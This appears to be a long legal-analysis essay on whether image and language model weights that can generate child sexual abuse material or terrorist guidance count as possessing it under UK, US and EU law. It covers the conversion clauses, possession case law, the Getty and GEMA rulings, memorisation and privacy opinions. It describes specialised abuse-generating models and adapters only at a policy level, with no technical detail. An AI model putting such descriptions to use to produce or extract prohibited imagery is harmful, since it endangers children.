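# Whether model weights that can generate prohibited content count as possessing it

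## Model weights and the law of possession

An artificial intelligence model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine what it outputs. An image model's weights contain no viewable pictures, but a person who runs the model may be able to produce pictures that are illegal to possess. The law could treat the weights as the prohibited content in another form, as an unlawful tool, as a product whose provider must add safeguards, or as ordinary software that is lawful until someone misuses it. The dispute is about the legal status of a latent capability, meaning what a model could produce, whether or not anyone has made it do so.

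Legislators have gone furthest with child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whose legal definition differs by country and in some places includes wholly synthetic images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a UK-based organisation that monitors this material worldwide, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025 (*Harm without limits*, 2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. In the first half of 2026 it assessed 6,310 AI-generated images that met the legal definition, about 40 per cent more than in all of 2025 (bdnews24.com, *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). This newer count covers only still images (InternetUA, 2026). Both counts include only what the foundation's analysts examined, so they don't measure how much material exists.

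### What is in the file

The UK Human Rights Blog (2025) describes weights as "large arrays of numbers" in explaining a copyright claim by the picture agency Getty against Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion. Training sets these numbers. For a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, developers add random noise to a picture and have the model predict the noise. When the prediction is off, the training program adjusts the weights slightly. After a huge number of captioned pictures, the weights encode a general ability to move noise a little closer to a picture that fits a given set of words.

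To produce a picture, the model uses that skill repeatedly, in a sequence that *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes. A text encoder converts the user's prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The model starts from random noise in a compressed form, which takes less computation to process than full-size pixels. It then removes noise in dozens of small steps, using the text vector at each one, and a decoder expands the result into a viewable image. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the finished image as a sample from the conditional distribution p(x | c), where x is the image and c is the text. This means the software draws a picture from the enormous range that the words make likely, rather than looking up a stored picture that matches them. The same words with different starting noise will usually give a different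 picture.

The fact that a weights file contains numbers proves little, because an ordinary digital photograph is also a string of numbers, and an encrypted archive of photographs looks like gibberish until someone enters the password. Weights differ from these files in how their numbers relate to pictures. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that the data in a zip file corresponds one-to-one to the image it encodes, whereas weights encode a learned function. Unzipping the archive produces the same photograph every time. No equivalent operation unpacks a model into a set of pictures, although models do sometimes reproduce near-exact copies of items in their training data, which engineers call memorisation.

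People also alter models after training. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, narrower set of examples, so that its output shifts towards them. An adapter has a similar effect but leaves the original model unchanged. It is a small add-on file of weights that changes what a larger model produces, and the common kind is called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation. Hobbyists and companies use adapters for many innocent purposes, such as producing a particular art style. An adapter works only with the larger model, but people can copy and trade it separately.

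In December 2025, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation found 202 separate models for generating abuse material on offer on one dark-web forum, including some trained to reproduce the likeness of identified victims. These are specialised models, meaning models or adapters made or altered to produce one kind of content. A general-purpose model may be able to produce some of the same content, but it was not built for that purpose.

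### What it means to possess something

In England and Wales, section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 makes it an offence to possess an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child. A pseudo-photograph is an image, however made, that appears to be a photograph, so the section covers realistic AI-generated images. The Act does not define possession, so judges have borrowed from drugs law, where possession means physical custody or control of a thing and knowledge that one has it.

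The current test comes from the Court of Appeal's *Cyprian Okoro (No 3) v R* (2018). Police had found a video of child abuse in a password-protected folder on Okoro's phone. He claimed it had arrived uninvited over WhatsApp and he had never watched it. The judges required the prosecution to prove that the images were within his custody or control, so that he was capable of accessing them, and that he knew he had an image or a group of images. He did not need to know what they showed. The court relied on an earlier case about a man with a bag of DVDs, where the prosecution had to prove that he knew of the discs but not that he knew what was on them.

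Ignorance of the content is considered at a later stage, as a defence. A defendant can escape conviction by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that he had not seen the image and had no cause to suspect it was indecent. He can also show that he had a legitimate reason for having it, or that someone sent it to him unasked and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Okoro lost his appeal. He had accepted that he knew he had received images and that they were on his phone, and nobody disputed that he could have opened them.

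Custody or control is harder to establish when the thing is data. In *R v Porter* (2006), police recovered 3,575 still images and 40 video files from a man's computers, most of them deleted before the raid. Investigators needed equipment that the US government supplied and the public could not get to recover some 2,700 of the stills. The trial judge told the jury that the man possessed the deleted files because he possessed the hard disk they were on. The Court of Appeal disagreed and quashed his convictions for possession. According to trewmte's transcript of the judgment, *Deleted data may not amount to possession*, an image is in someone's control if, for example, he has "the ability to produce it on his screen", print it or send it to someone else. The jury decides whether he has that ability, and may consider his skills and the software he owns. The judges expected the answer to change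 as computers improved and more people learned to use them.

It is easy to confuse possessing a disk with possessing the images on it. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, examined another conviction in which the judge had wrongly told the jury to consider whether the defendant possessed the disks.

*Porter* is awkward to apply to weights. If holding a disk is not the same as holding the images on it, then holding a model file does not by itself prove possession of the images it can generate. But the judges also measured control by what a person can bring up on a screen, and a person with a working image model can bring up many images. The case concerned pictures that had already been on the defendant's computers, so the judges had no reason to consider pictures that nobody had made yet.

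English law is much clearer about a generated picture than about a laptop that holds a model and no output. *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, interprets "making" an image very broadly, to include downloading one or opening an email attachment that contains one. An AI image that could pass for a photograph falls under the same law as a photograph. Cartoons, drawings and other non-photographic images come under a separate offence of possessing "prohibited images" of children, which has its own threshold.

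### Why holding alone can be a crime

Possession offences for content are unusual. Much material that is unlawful to publish is lawful to keep. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law against keeping obscene material at home, holding that a government may not legislate to control a person's private thoughts.

The US Supreme Court treated child abuse images differently in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), after police found four photographs in Osborne's home. It held that Ohio could ban possession of such pictures, although it ordered a new trial for Osborne because of a fault in the jury instructions. Its main reason was that punishing people who keep the pictures reduces demand, and with it the abuse of children to supply that demand. The court added that each picture is a lasting record of the child's abuse, so the law should encourage owners to destroy it.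 It also cited evidence that abusers use the pictures to seduce other children.

The first two reasons assume that a real child was in front of a camera. Only the third applies directly to an image of a child who does not exist. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the Budapest Convention, the 2001 treaty on cybercrime, acknowledges that realistic images with no real child in them may not harm anyone depicted. It justifies the ban on the ground that such images might be used to draw children into abuse. It presents the wider claim that this material encourages offending only as something "widely believed". Two treaty committees took up the issue again in June 2026. The Council of Europe's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Exploitation and Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) records their position that the existing treaty offences already cover fully synthetic material, and that perpetrators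 use it to groom children and to make abuse seem normal.

Anyone who wants to extend a possession offence to model weights therefore has to say which of these reasons applies to weights. A model trained on photographs of victims raises different concerns from one trained on holiday photos and paintings, even if both could produce the same image.

### Three kinds of rule

Mai and colleagues sort the criminal law in this area by the act it punishes: creating content, possessing it, distributing it, creating or providing a tool or service that produces it, and creating or providing materials that teach people how to produce it. The first three are content offences, which concern the prohibited material itself. *Okoro* and *Porter* were both content cases, in which the prosecution has to show that the prohibited material is present.

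A tool offence is a crime of making, holding or supplying a thing designed to produce prohibited material. The idea is much older than AI. The Budapest Convention has a comparable offence for hacking tools, and its drafters looked back to a 1929 treaty on counterfeiting currency. Useful objects often have criminal uses too, and according to the Council of Europe, the drafters debated at length which devices to cover. If the offence covered only devices designed exclusively for crime, prosecutors would hardly ever be able to prove it. If it covered every device, guilt would depend entirely on the owner's intention. They settled on devices "objectively designed, or adapted, primarily for the purpose of committing an offence", and also required a specific intent that the device be used for crime. The UK's new offence concerning a CSA image-generator, in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, is also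 a tool offence.

England bans possession of a "paedophile manual", which falls somewhere between a picture and a tool. The law forbids the text because of what it helps a reader do. People who compare model weights to pictures or to tools tend to overlook this ban.

A safeguards duty allows a capable system to be offered only with adequate measures against prohibited output. The duty falls on whoever offers the system to others, and why someone built the system matters less than what the provider did to prevent abuse. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 imposes a version of this duty on search services and on services where users share content with one another. They must take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering the most serious illegal material. Campaigners want a stronger duty for AI developers. Hannah Swirsky, the Internet Watch Foundation's head of policy, told reporters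 in October 2026 that companies must "build tools which cannot be abused this way".

A country can have all three kinds of rule, and a file might fall under more than one of them, or none.

### Five files on a laptop

Suppose that police seize a laptop with five files on it.

- **File A** is an encrypted archive of illegal images.
- **File B** is a general-purpose image model. Its developer published the weights so that anyone could download, run and alter them, which is known as open-weight release.
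- **File C** is a model much like B, except that its training set included illegal images.
- **File D** is an adapter that somebody made to produce abuse imagery.
- **File E** is model B after capability removal, meaning any method meant to leave a model unable to produce a kind of content. One such method is unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses the influence of certain data or the ability to produce certain content.

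Suppose also that the owner knows all five files are there, has the password to the archive and has software that can run the models. The machine contains no generated images. Custody and knowledge of the files are then established, and the remaining question is what each file is.

A stores pictures, whereas B stores a learned ability to make them. B and C might behave almost identically and differ only in their history. D differs from B in its purpose, and it cannot produce anything without a model such as B. E began as B, but someone has since tried to remove its ability to make the pictures. The following sections apply each view of the law to these five files.

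## The view that weights are already covered as data convertible into images

Prosecutors can charge the owner of File A, the encrypted archive, under existing law. In the 1990s, British and American legislators decided that stored data can count as an image if someone can convert it into one. Some scholars think this rule already covers certain AI models, since a model is also stored data from which a person can get pictures.

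### The conversion clauses

For the English image offences, section 7 of the *Protection of Children Act 1978* defines a photograph to include its negative and "data stored on a computer disc or by other electronic means" that is "capable of conversion into a photograph". Section 7(9)(b) has a matching rule for data that can be converted into an indecent pseudo-photograph. Convertible data, meaning stored data that someone can convert into an image, therefore has the same legal status as the image itself.

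Parliament passed these rules in 1994. Police and child-safety campaigners had worried that digital technology would fall outside an Act written for film and paper prints, according to *The Conflation of Images and the Problem of Making*, an article on the English image offences. In 2008 Parliament added tracings and other images derived from photographs, and data convertible into such images.

Congress made a similar change in 1996. 18 U.S.C. 2256(5) defines a "visual depiction" to include undeveloped film, videotape and stored data "which is capable of conversion into a visual image". A 2008 amendment added data in transit, "whether or not stored in a permanent format". The separate federal offence for obscene images of children, as printed in the 2010 U.S. Code, uses the same conversion wording.

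Without clauses covering data that can be converted into images, a collector could compress or encrypt his pictures and argue that he possessed only numbers. The US Department of Justice's *Citizen's Guide To U.S. Federal Law On Child Pornography* treats electronic data that can be converted into an illegal image as an illegal depiction. In the UK, *Illegal content judgements guidance*, written for online services by the communications regulator Ofcom, lists compressed files and links, but not models, among the forms that illegal material may take. It repeats the wording on conversion for photographs but omits it from its paragraphs on pseudo-photographs.

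### From archive to model

Most of section 7 readily applies to an image model. A weights file is electronically stored data, and section 7 covers such data even if nobody has converted it yet, just as American law covers undeveloped film. The output also qualifies if it is realistic enough. It is less clear whether generating an image from the weights counts as "conversion".

A prosecutor could point out that no digital picture can be viewed from its file alone. An ordinary photo file needs software that can read the format, and an encrypted archive also needs a password, which may exist only in its owner's head. Section 7 does not require the data to be self-sufficient, and it sets no limit on how complicated the conversion may be. A model needs software and a prompt, and on this argument the prompt is equivalent to a password.

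The comparison's weakness is that a password does not affect what the archive contains. A wrong password opens nothing, whereas a different prompt produces a different picture. A generated picture is x = G(w, c, z), where w is the weights, c the prompt and z the random starting noise. If all three are fixed, along with the software and its settings, the same picture normally comes out every time, but if only w is fixed, x could be any of an enormous range of pictures.

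There must also be some limit on what the person converting a file may add. Subtracting any file from any picture of the same size gives a string of numbers, or key, that produces the picture when added back to the file. If the owner of a holiday video may use a key tailored to the result, the video is "capable of conversion" into anything. Nobody would call the video contraband, because the picture comes from the key.

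A prompt contains much less information. A few words can produce an image with a million pixels, and the model supplies nearly everything that makes it look like a photograph. By this measure, weights are closer to the archive than to the holiday video, which is probably the best technical argument for the view.

This view faces further problems in American law. A visual depiction falls under section 2256(8) only if it shows sexually explicit conduct and also meets one of three conditions: its production involved a real minor, it is a computer image that an ordinary viewer would think shows a real minor, or someone made it to look like an identifiable minor. A general-purpose model can produce landscapes just as readily, so it is odd to say its weights depict sexual conduct.

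A prosecutor might have a stronger case against a model trained on abuse photographs, by arguing that real children were involved in its production. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, makes that argument about the pictures such a model generates. She does not extend it to the model itself, and she thinks existing federal law does not cover models trained on abuse photographs.

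### Gorwa and Veale's unanswered question

Gorwa and Veale (2024) give the fullest scholarly version of the argument in *Moderating model marketplaces*, a study of the websites where people share AI models. They distinguish memorisation from "semantic reconstruction", where a model expresses the same ideas as its training data in a new form, such as by imitating an artist's style.

They think the memorised case is fairly easy to decide. If people can readily extract the content, hosting the model is in effect hosting the content. They compare the model to a compressed file that everyone knows how to open. If the law treated such a file differently from its contents, people could share abuse material without liability. They require extraction to meet "some threshold of simplicity", which they don't specify. They consider semantic reconstruction more ambiguous and think the answer varies between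 areas of law.

Gorwa and Veale quote the wording on data convertible into images in UK law on child abuse images, and write that there are "undoubtedly conditions where a generative model would fall into that category". They do not list the conditions. But in discussing a different offence, which covers intimate images of adults, they ask when a model becomes legally equivalent to an image it could produce. This might happen when someone bundles the model with a suitable prompt or publicises one, or as soon as the model has the latent ability to produce such an image of a real person without anyone supplying a picture of them. They leave the question open, and it applies equally to child abuse images.

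Mai and colleagues suggest a narrower test. For them the technical question is whether a specific image can be recovered from the weights, and they consider it unclear whether even memorisation would satisfy the existing offences. So there are at least three ways to read the conversion clause:

- **The recovery reading** covers a model only if someone can get a particular illegal image back out of it.
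- **The bundle reading** also covers a model that comes with a prompt known to produce an illegal image.
- **The latent-ability reading** covers any model that could produce one.

The neighbouring words in both statutes favour the recovery reading. Section 7 puts convertible data next to photographic negatives, and the American definition puts it next to undeveloped film. The invisible, or latent, image on exposed film is very different from a latent capability, because the exposure has already settled what the photograph will show and developing the film only makes it visible.

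The bundle reading has some merit, since a model with a fixed prompt and fixed noise behaves much like a compressed file. But it may rarely be needed. Under Ofcom's guidance, a post that directs other users to how such material "may be found or created" is itself illegal content, so someone who publishes the prompt may already be in legal trouble, whatever the status of the weights.

### Control and knowledge

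Papers on AI, including the one by Mai and colleagues, sometimes cite the *Protection of Children Act 1978* for simple possession (possession with no plan to share). That offence is in section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988. Section 1(1)(c) of the 1978 Act covers only people who have the images "with a view to their being distributed or shown". This mistake does not affect the conversion argument, because section 160(4) applies the definitions in section 7 of the 1978 Act to simple possession too.

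Even if weights are convertible data, the prosecution still has to prove custody or control. The deleted pictures in *R v Porter* were convertible, since investigators did turn them back into pictures. But the defendant has to be able to do the conversion, and it is not enough that someone else could.

Under the *Porter* test of what a person can bring up on a screen, possession of a model's images would depend on the owner's computer and skills. Someone who downloads weights but cannot run them is in much the same position as Porter, while the test helps the prosecution if the person has a working system. But undeleting a file recovers something that was already there, and it would be a stretch to apply the same test to pictures that had never existed.

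Hong Kong's *Prevention of Child Pornography Ordinance* is drafted more broadly than section 7. It covers convertible data "and anything containing such data", a phrase that section 7 lacks and that would seem to include the disk.

A separate problem is whether the owner knows about the images. *Atkins v DPP* (2000) concerned copies of images that a web browser had automatically saved in its cache, a temporary store on the computer. The Divisional Court held that a man who did not know about the cache did not possess the copies in it. Similarly, the owner of a model knows that he has the model, as Atkins knew that he had a computer, but he may not know that anyone could recover a particular memorised photograph from it.

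The latent-ability reading makes knowledge much easier to prove. *Okoro* does not require a defendant to know what an image shows. If the whole weights file counts as an image, a prosecutor could argue that the owner knew he had the file and that it could make pictures. The owner could not rely on never having heard of section 7, since ignorance of the law is no defence.

He would then have to prove one of the three statutory defences. After several years of news reports about what image models can produce, he would struggle to show that he had no cause to suspect his own model. The defence that it was sent to him unasked would not apply. The remaining defence is a legitimate reason for having it, such as illustrating a newsletter, but *The Conflation of Images and the Problem of Making* advises courts to define legitimate reasons narrowly.

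A court also could not easily confine this reading to possession. In *R v Bowden*, the Court of Appeal reasoned that downloading counts as "making" because it puts a new file on the computer. If weights are a pseudo-photograph, downloading a model is therefore making one. The maximum sentence for making is ten years, against five for simple possession, and the three possession defences do not apply to making. Sentencing guidelines treat ordinary downloading as possession, but they help a defendant only after conviction.

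### Language models as records and manuals

Similar arguments apply to text. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 covers collecting information "likely to be useful to a person committing or preparing an act of terrorism", or possessing a document or record that contains it. Gorwa and Veale think a language model that could rephrase the gist of a terrorist training manual would probably meet the "likely to be useful" standard. They mistakenly describe the section as a ban on dissemination. Because it covers collection and possession, it is more relevant to weights on a laptop than their description suggests.

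Section 58 has no conversion clause, so a prosecutor would have to show that the model contains the information now. In one way that is easier than with pictures, because reworded instructions are still the same instructions, whereas a second photograph of the same scene is a different photograph. The prosecutor therefore would not need to recover an exact copy. Some models do also contain exact copies of training data. Gorwa and Veale cite a finding that GPT-J, an open-source language model, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data.

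A model might also assemble an answer from harmless facts that no single document put together, and it is then hard to say that a record "contained" the answer before anyone asked the question. In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords also narrowed the section 58 offence to information that would typically be useful to terrorists rather than to ordinary people, which excludes an everyday street map. A general-purpose language model is useful to ordinary people in many ways. A small model trained only on attack manuals would be a much more plausible "record", and its owner would need a reasonable excuse for having it.

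Section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, England's ban on paedophile manuals, prohibits possession of any item containing advice or guidance about sexually abusing children. Mai and colleagues note that the ban extends to material that helps people create AI-generated imagery. "Item" includes anything in which information of any description is recorded, which on its face is broad enough to cover a weights file.

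An image model contains no advice, even if an offender would find it useful. A written guide stored beside it could be an illegal item, but that would not make the model one. A language model is a better candidate, but whether it qualifies depends on how "contains" is read. If "contains" means that the model could give the advice under some prompt, a chatbot that refuses almost every such request might still be an illegal item. If it means that someone can readily get the advice out, a model trained to give such advice would qualify and an ordinary chatbot with effective refusals would not. The narrower meaning is more natural for an offence about manuals.

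### The overbreadth objection

On the latent-ability reading, nearly every capable image model would be contraband. According to Gorwa and Veale, Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosted more than 300,000 model repositories in August 2023, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was among its ten most downloaded models. Most people who download a general image generator presumably want to make ordinary pictures. If the model's latent ability were enough, they would all possess an illegal image, and under *Bowden* they would also have made one.

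Pfefferkorn compares models to cameras and photo-editing software. Owning Photoshop is legal, but using it in certain ways is a crime. She notes that when Congress bans a tool, it picks one whose main or only function is illegal, such as an eavesdropping device. She thinks any new offence would need to protect people who had no reason to know that a model's training data included abuse images. LAION-5B, a dataset widely used to train image generators, turned out to contain links to at least 1,000 known abuse images.

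The drafting history is another reason not to read the clause too literally. Section 7(9)(b) lacked the word "indecent" before "pseudo-photograph" until Parliament added it in 2008. Under a literal reading of the earlier wording, data for any realistic composite picture counted as an indecent image, even if the picture showed a cathedral.

Under the latent-ability reading, almost all of the millions of people who use local image models would be breaking a serious criminal law. Charges under either Act need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who is unlikely to pursue a graphic designer for owning an image generator, but users would still be relying on an official not to enforce the law. *The Conflation of Images and the Problem of Making* finds potential for injustice in the making offence, where a person with a good reason for downloading an image similarly depends wholly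 on the prosecutor's discretion.

A court might instead limit the clause to specialised models. That would catch the worst cases, but the clause is only about what data can become. A judge who added a test of why the data was made would be creating a new offence aimed at tools.

The better reply is to abandon the latent-ability reading. Gorwa and Veale's threshold of simplicity, or a requirement to recover a specific image, would leave ordinary models legal while still covering anyone who used a model to hide photographs. The view would then cover far fewer models, depending on how often people can recover training images. A model built solely to produce abuse imagery would not be covered if it had memorised nothing illegal. English courts tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and the Home Office has taken the position that existing law does not cover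 the models themselves. Of the three readings, only the recovery reading seems reasonably safe to rely on in a prosecution.

### The five files

The table assumes, as before, that the owner knows about each file and can run the models.

| File | Recovery reading | Bundle reading | Latent-ability reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: encrypted archive | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| B: general-purpose model | Not covered | Covered only with a prompt known to work | Covered |
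| C: model with illegal images in its training set | Covered if someone can recover one of them | Same as B, or if someone can recover an image | Covered |
| D: adapter made for abuse imagery | Covered if, run with B, it reproduces an illegal image from its training | Probably covered when kept with B | Covered when kept with B |
| E: model B after capability removal | Not covered | Covered only if a known prompt still works | Depends on what the model can still do |

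C raises the *Atkins* problem even on the recovery reading. The owner knows he has the model, but he may not know what was in its training set, let alone that one of those pictures can be recovered. The 2008 rule on derived images might give a prosecutor another argument, that C's output is "derived from" the photographs used to train it. But every training picture influences a model slightly, so that argument would also face the overbreadth objection.

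D is harder to classify. It can't be converted into an image on its own, but an encrypted archive can't be opened without its password either, and here the owner has both parts. Whoever trained the adapter has also already narrowed what the combined model will produce, which is part of what a prompt does. D and B together therefore look more like a bundle than B does without a prompt. Even so, the two files may not contain any particular picture, and a court that required one would have to acquit the owner of possessing an image, though he might be guilty of something else.

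Under *Porter*, the relevant question for E would be what the person who has the file can do. If a specialist laboratory could restore the lost ability but the owner could not, he would have a good argument that the pictures were outside his control.

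## The view that weights are not the images they can produce

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, thinks the older image offences do not cover model weights. In the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, published on 11 May 2026, officials wrote that making, possessing and distributing AI-generated abuse images was already a crime in the UK, but that models fine-tuned to produce them were "not currently illegal". The officials were describing off-the-shelf models that offenders train on large collections of abuse images, or on the likeness of a particular child, and then sell. If any weights counted as images under the existing law, these would have been the obvious ones to prosecute.

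A ministry's opinion does not bind a court, and the ministry gave this one without legal reasoning, in a document explaining why the country needed a new offence. The new offence is slightly better evidence for this view. Possessing a CSA image-generator carries up to five years in prison. If such a model were already an indecent pseudo-photograph, downloading it would fall under the "making" offence, which carries up to ten years, so Parliament would have created a lighter offence for conduct that was already a crime. This is still weak evidence, because criminal offences often overlap.

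The legal reasoning would probably rest on the difference between a stored picture and a learned function. A new picture is created only when someone runs the model, and English law already punishes that step, so a person who generates abuse imagery can be prosecuted even if the weights are lawful. The argument assumes that the weights contain no pictures, which is partly a question of fact. Judges have examined that question most closely in copyright cases.

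### Getty v Stability AI

The main English authority is the High Court's decision in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, issued on 4 November 2025. Getty accused Stability AI of training Stable Diffusion on millions of its photographs without permission. Before closing arguments, Getty dropped its training claim because it had no evidence that any training took place in the UK, and its output claim because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the examples. *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that Getty also had trouble proving that the weights copied or stored its pictures.

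That left a claim about the weights themselves. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a person who knows or has reason to believe that an article is an "infringing copy" of a work infringes copyright by importing it, possessing it in the course of a business or distributing it. An imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that making the weights had involved copying its photographs onto servers during training, and that the weights were therefore an infringing copy even though they contained no photographs.

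Stability replied first that the Copyright Act covers only physical articles. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed, holding that an electronic copy in cloud storage can be an infringing copy. Stability had also cited property cases in which judges held that nobody can possess pure information, but she found them unhelpful because they were not about possession under the Act. The ruling therefore gives little support to the argument that weights are too intangible to possess.

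Stability's second reply succeeded. The judge held that an infringing copy must be a copy, or at least have contained one at some point. She drew on *Sony v Ball* (2004), where a memory chip held copied data for a fraction of a second and was an infringing copy only during that time. Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained a copy, and she described them as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

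Professor Brox, an expert witness, compared a training dataset of about 220 terabytes with a weights file of 3.44 gigabytes. A file that size has less than one byte for each of five billion pictures. The weights therefore can't hold all the training pictures, but they could still hold some, since 3.44 gigabytes is enough for tens of thousands of ordinary compressed photographs.

The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of training pictures. According to the parties' agreed technical primer, a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some to memorise individual items. The primer describes repetition of the same data in training as the presumed main cause of memorisation.

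Getty had accepted that these weights contained none of its works, and nobody had produced evidence that the model had memorised one, so the High Court did not decide that image models never contain copies. The judge also refused to rely on the factual analogies that the lawyers, mostly Stability's, had offered her. A defence lawyer could cite the case to argue that training a model on a picture does not put the picture in the weights, but it would be much weaker authority if an investigator had extracted a training picture from the model.

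The High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal in a short ruling on 16 December 2025, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. She thought reasonable lawyers could differ about the meaning of "infringing copy", and noted that no court had previously considered how the term applies to an AI model. Getty has since taken its case to the Court of Appeal, according to *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

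Even a win for Getty would be hard to use in a criminal case. Getty argues that copying during training makes the weights infringing, even if they contain none of the copied images. The image offences have no such general rule. A photograph is indecent because of what it shows, and a file does not become a photograph because someone committed an offence while making it.

### GEMA v OpenAI

A week after the *Getty* judgment, the Munich Regional Court found that some language models did contain copies. GEMA, a German organisation that licenses music for songwriters and publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT produced recognisable lyrics in response to simple prompts. The judges compared these with the originals and ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. They concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this was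 legally reproduction.

OpenAI argued that its models reflect what they learned from the whole training set and do not store particular texts. The court thought it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probabilities spread across the weights. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", which includes copies that people need a machine to perceive. Germany's exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for analysis, did not apply because keeping the lyrics in the model was not analysis.

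OpenAI's appeal was still pending in July 2026, according to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on a second GEMA case in the same court, against the AI music company Suno. GEMA alleged that Suno had stored and used hits such as "Forever Young" in a way that made the results hard to tell from the originals, as n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) reported. GEMA largely won on 31 July, although that judgment isn't final either. The court barred Suno both from copying certain songs and from training on them without permission, so the result alone does not establish that the songs are in Suno's weights.

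The evidence probably explains most of the difference between *Getty* and *GEMA v OpenAI*. GEMA had outputs that matched its members' lyrics, whereas Getty conceded that the weights held no copies. Lyrics are also easier to compare than photographs, because it is easy to check whether two texts share a long run of words, while two pictures can be alike in composition and differ in every pixel.

The statutes differ less than they seem to. The Munich judges applied the basic right to control reproduction, while Getty had to rely on a narrower rule against dealing in infringing copies. But the British Act also defines copying broadly, as reproduction "in any material form", including electronic storage. Given evidence like GEMA's, an English judge could follow the reasoning in *Getty* and still find that a model contains a copy.

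Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable for infringing responses from its Gemini model. A ruling from the court may not settle whether the weights themselves are a copy, because liability for a response doesn't depend on that.

### Cooper and Grimmelmann on memorised works

The Munich court inferred what a model contained from what it produced. The best defence of that inference is in *The Files Are in the Computer* (2024), by the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann. They define a model as having memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that particular piece. They argue that such a model is a copy of what it has memorised.

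Cooper and Grimmelmann work from American copyright law, which defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive it, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". A hard drive with a song on it is a copy of the song, even though people need a device to hear it. They argue that a drive containing weights that have memorised the song is legally a copy too, even though no engineer can identify the particular numbers that hold it.

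AI companies usually reply that models learn only patterns, but a pattern can be general or very specific. "Sunsets are often orange" is a pattern, and so is the exact arrangement of light and dark in one photograph of a sunset. If the weights encode that arrangement closely enough to reproduce the photograph, calling it a pattern does not show that the weights contain no copy.

Another reply is that the user creates the copy by prompting for it. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that memorisation happens during training, and that a later prompt can only bring out what is already there. This is convincing when the prompt is short. If a ten-word caption brings back a near-exact copy of a photograph, most of the image must have come from the model. But a user who pastes a whole song into a chatbot and gets it back has learned nothing about the weights.

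Their argument also helps the other side, because a model is a copy only of what it has memorised, and most of what a general-purpose model can produce is new. The claim that weights are not the images they can produce therefore holds up well for new images, but not for memorised ones. They also leave open whether a memorised copy is unlawful, since American law allows some copying as fair use.

### Personal data in models

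European privacy regulators have had a similar dispute over whether a model contains personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. If it does, the people concerned may have rights over the model itself, such as a right to have the data erased.

In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data. These models break text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and learn numerical relationships between them. The authority thought neither the fragments nor the relationships amount to information about a particular person. On this view, people could exercise their rights over what a chatbot says about them, but not over the weights, and unlawful training would not make it unlawful to use the finished model. The authority knew that researchers had extracted training data from models, but it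 thought doing so might take disproportionate effort.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejected such a general answer in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It accepted that a model can be anonymous, but only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of getting such data through ordinary queries, is insignificant. Regulators must judge this case by case, considering the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

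The Board was firmer about models designed to provide personal data about people in their training sets, which it said cannot be anonymous. Its example was a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate them. The Home Office describes a trade in uncomfortably similar models, and its *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet mentions a web page with links to models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. By the Board's reasoning, those weights probably contain the victims' personal data. That would not make them photographs of the victims, because information about a face can fall far short of a picture of it.

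The Board's position is easier to defend than Hamburg's, since a general claim about how models represent text cannot rule out that a particular model has memorised a particular passage. Hamburg's argument about fragments of words also applies poorly to image models, which can memorise a face without processing a name. Still, the Board's test is looser than a criminal court's would be, because it takes account of what anyone is reasonably likely to do, whereas *Porter* is about what the defendant could do. Data protection law also requires the developer to be able to show that it complies, while in a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove possession.

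### What carries over to criminal possession

In these disputes, judges and regulators gave weight to proof that someone could extract a particular item. The *Getty* judge attached no importance to the mere fact that training had exposed the weights to a picture. This fits the recovery reading of the conversion clause.

Copyright definitions do not transfer neatly to the offence of possessing a pseudo-photograph. A copyright claimant has to show that the defendant copied an original, but a wholly new image can qualify as a pseudo-photograph. A prosecutor could therefore accept every factual finding in *Getty*, including that the weights contain no copies, and still argue that they are "capable of conversion" into an illegal image.

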